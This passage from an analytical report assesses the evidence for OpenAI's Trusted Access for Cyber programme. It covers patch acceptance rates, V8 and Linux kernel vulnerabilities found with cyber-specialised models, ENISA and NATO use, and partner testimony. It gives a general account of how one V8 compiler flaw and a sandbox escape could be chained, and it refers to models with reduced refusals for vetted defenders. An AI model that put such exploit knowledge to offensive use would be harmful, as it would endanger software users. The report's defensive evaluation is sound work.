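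Patch the Planet comes closer to showing what security experts can do with OpenAI's models. OpenAI founded it in June with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects, including the Python programming language and cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. OpenAI pays researchers to use Codex Security and its advanced models to find flaws in the projects' code. The researchers remove duplicates, check the findings and test the fixes before sending anything to the projects' maintainers.

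This checking is valuable because AI can easily create more work for maintainers. OpenAI acknowledged that maintainers were having to sort through thousands of reports, many of them low-quality false alarms. It cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. A team that small gains little from a hundred new reports unless someone also helps fix the problems.

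By early November, Patch the Planet covered 65 projects. Its researchers had identified 1,885 issues and written 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of those patches, or about 69%, but that is only about one accepted patch for every four issues. The remaining issues were not necessarily worthless, since some may have been minor or still under review.

The accepted patches are good evidence that defenders benefited, because the maintainers did not have to take them. They are weaker evidence that TAC caused the benefit, because OpenAI paid for the experts, chose the projects with its partners, and did not say how many of the patches depended on a model with reduced refusals.

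### Flaws found by OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's own researchers made the most impressive discoveries. They used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine.

One flaw was in the compiler, which translates a page's code into faster instructions. The compiler sometimes skipped a safety check when converting a value to a whole number, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If the program used that number as a position in a list, it could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. The other flaw let an attacker escape the isolated area meant to contain such damage. OpenAI reported both flaws to Google, which fixed the compiler flaw and catalogued it as CVE-2026-15903.

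OpenAI also reported finding three critical flaws in a popular database, at least five in a mobile operating system, and more than 400 in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine. It did not name the products, and in August it was still arranging for the flaws to be disclosed and fixed.

The results for GPT-6 Cyber were larger. In tests that OpenAI described at the launch, researchers found 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox and built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Johnson reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI described at the launch.

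Firefox and Linux users are safer as a result. But OpenAI's researchers did not need a trusted access programme to use the company's models. Their work shows what skilled people could do with the models, so it is reasonable to expect that programme members could do something similar, though it does not show that they did.

TechSpot (2026) reported that developers were fixing nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities per Linux kernel release, after several years at roughly 500. This rise cannot be credited to OpenAI either, because many AI systems contributed to it. One was the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, which helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws across major open-source projects.

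### What members achieved

The clearest result from a member of Trusted Access for Cyber is small. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and developers published fixes for all four.

A larger European review is less useful for judging OpenAI because its published total does not separate the flaws found by OpenAI's models from those found by other companies' models. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, which responds to cyberattacks on EU institutions, reported on 27 software projects that they had examined with these models. They tested source code, not running systems. The software's maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 possible flaws as genuine. As Zorz notes in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026), this is the share of the issues that the maintainers assessed, so it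 may not hold for everything the models flagged. The result is still encouraging, since false alarms are a major complaint among maintainers.

So far, NATO has mostly used OpenAI's cybersecurity AI and practised with it. In early November, participants in Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn organized by NATO's cyber defence centre, used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI helped them. An exercise can show that people can use a tool, but not that the tool has stopped a real attack.

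Companies have mostly offered testimony. The most specific came from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of SpecterOps, who said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do jobs that his firm had tried on and off for weeks to do with older models, without success. Atkinson knows the work, but he compared the model only with earlier models, not with a skilled person or a rival tool, and OpenAI chose which testimony to publish.

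Other partners spoke mainly about the future. Accenture said combining OpenAI's models with its own services "will strengthen" its clients' resilience, and Cisco said it was "exploring" how to use the models in its products. Akamai was enthusiastic about early possibilities in a testimonial that OpenAI published for its partner programme, and looked forward to investigating more. These companies evidently thought the models worth trying, but none of their statements includes a number of flaws fixed or attacks prevented.

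OpenAI's evidence about small defenders is also thin. After attacks on American water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It said teams used this support to check their code and settings, write patches and confirm fixes while water service continued. This is the kind of help the April announcement promised, but OpenAI did not name the utilities or say how many flaws they repaired.

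### The missing comparison

OpenAI has not published a comparison between TAC members and similar defenders who lacked access. Members are likely to be better than average at security, since they were interested enough to apply and OpenAI judged them suitable. If they fix flaws faster than others, the reason may be their skill rather than their access.

TAC members are best compared with defenders who use the same general models under standard safeguards. By November, OpenAI considered those safeguards suitable for secure code review and patching, so a developer could do a lot of useful work without joining. TAC adds what members can do beyond that, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable when the ordinary model would have refused.

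OpenAI could measure whether access helps defenders through its $1 billion commitment. If more water utilities register than it can help at once, it could choose the first group at random and compare how quickly those utilities and those still waiting repair serious flaws over the next three months. It would also need to count false alarms and staff time, because a utility that spends a month investigating false alarms may be worse off.

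OpenAI has also not published a count of the fixes that depended on trusted access. A useful count would separate members from OpenAI's staff, and Blue from Red, and would include only flaws that the responsible organization had repaired. As OpenAI wrote in June, "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone." Even after a maintainer accepts a patch, users such as hospitals must install it to be protected.
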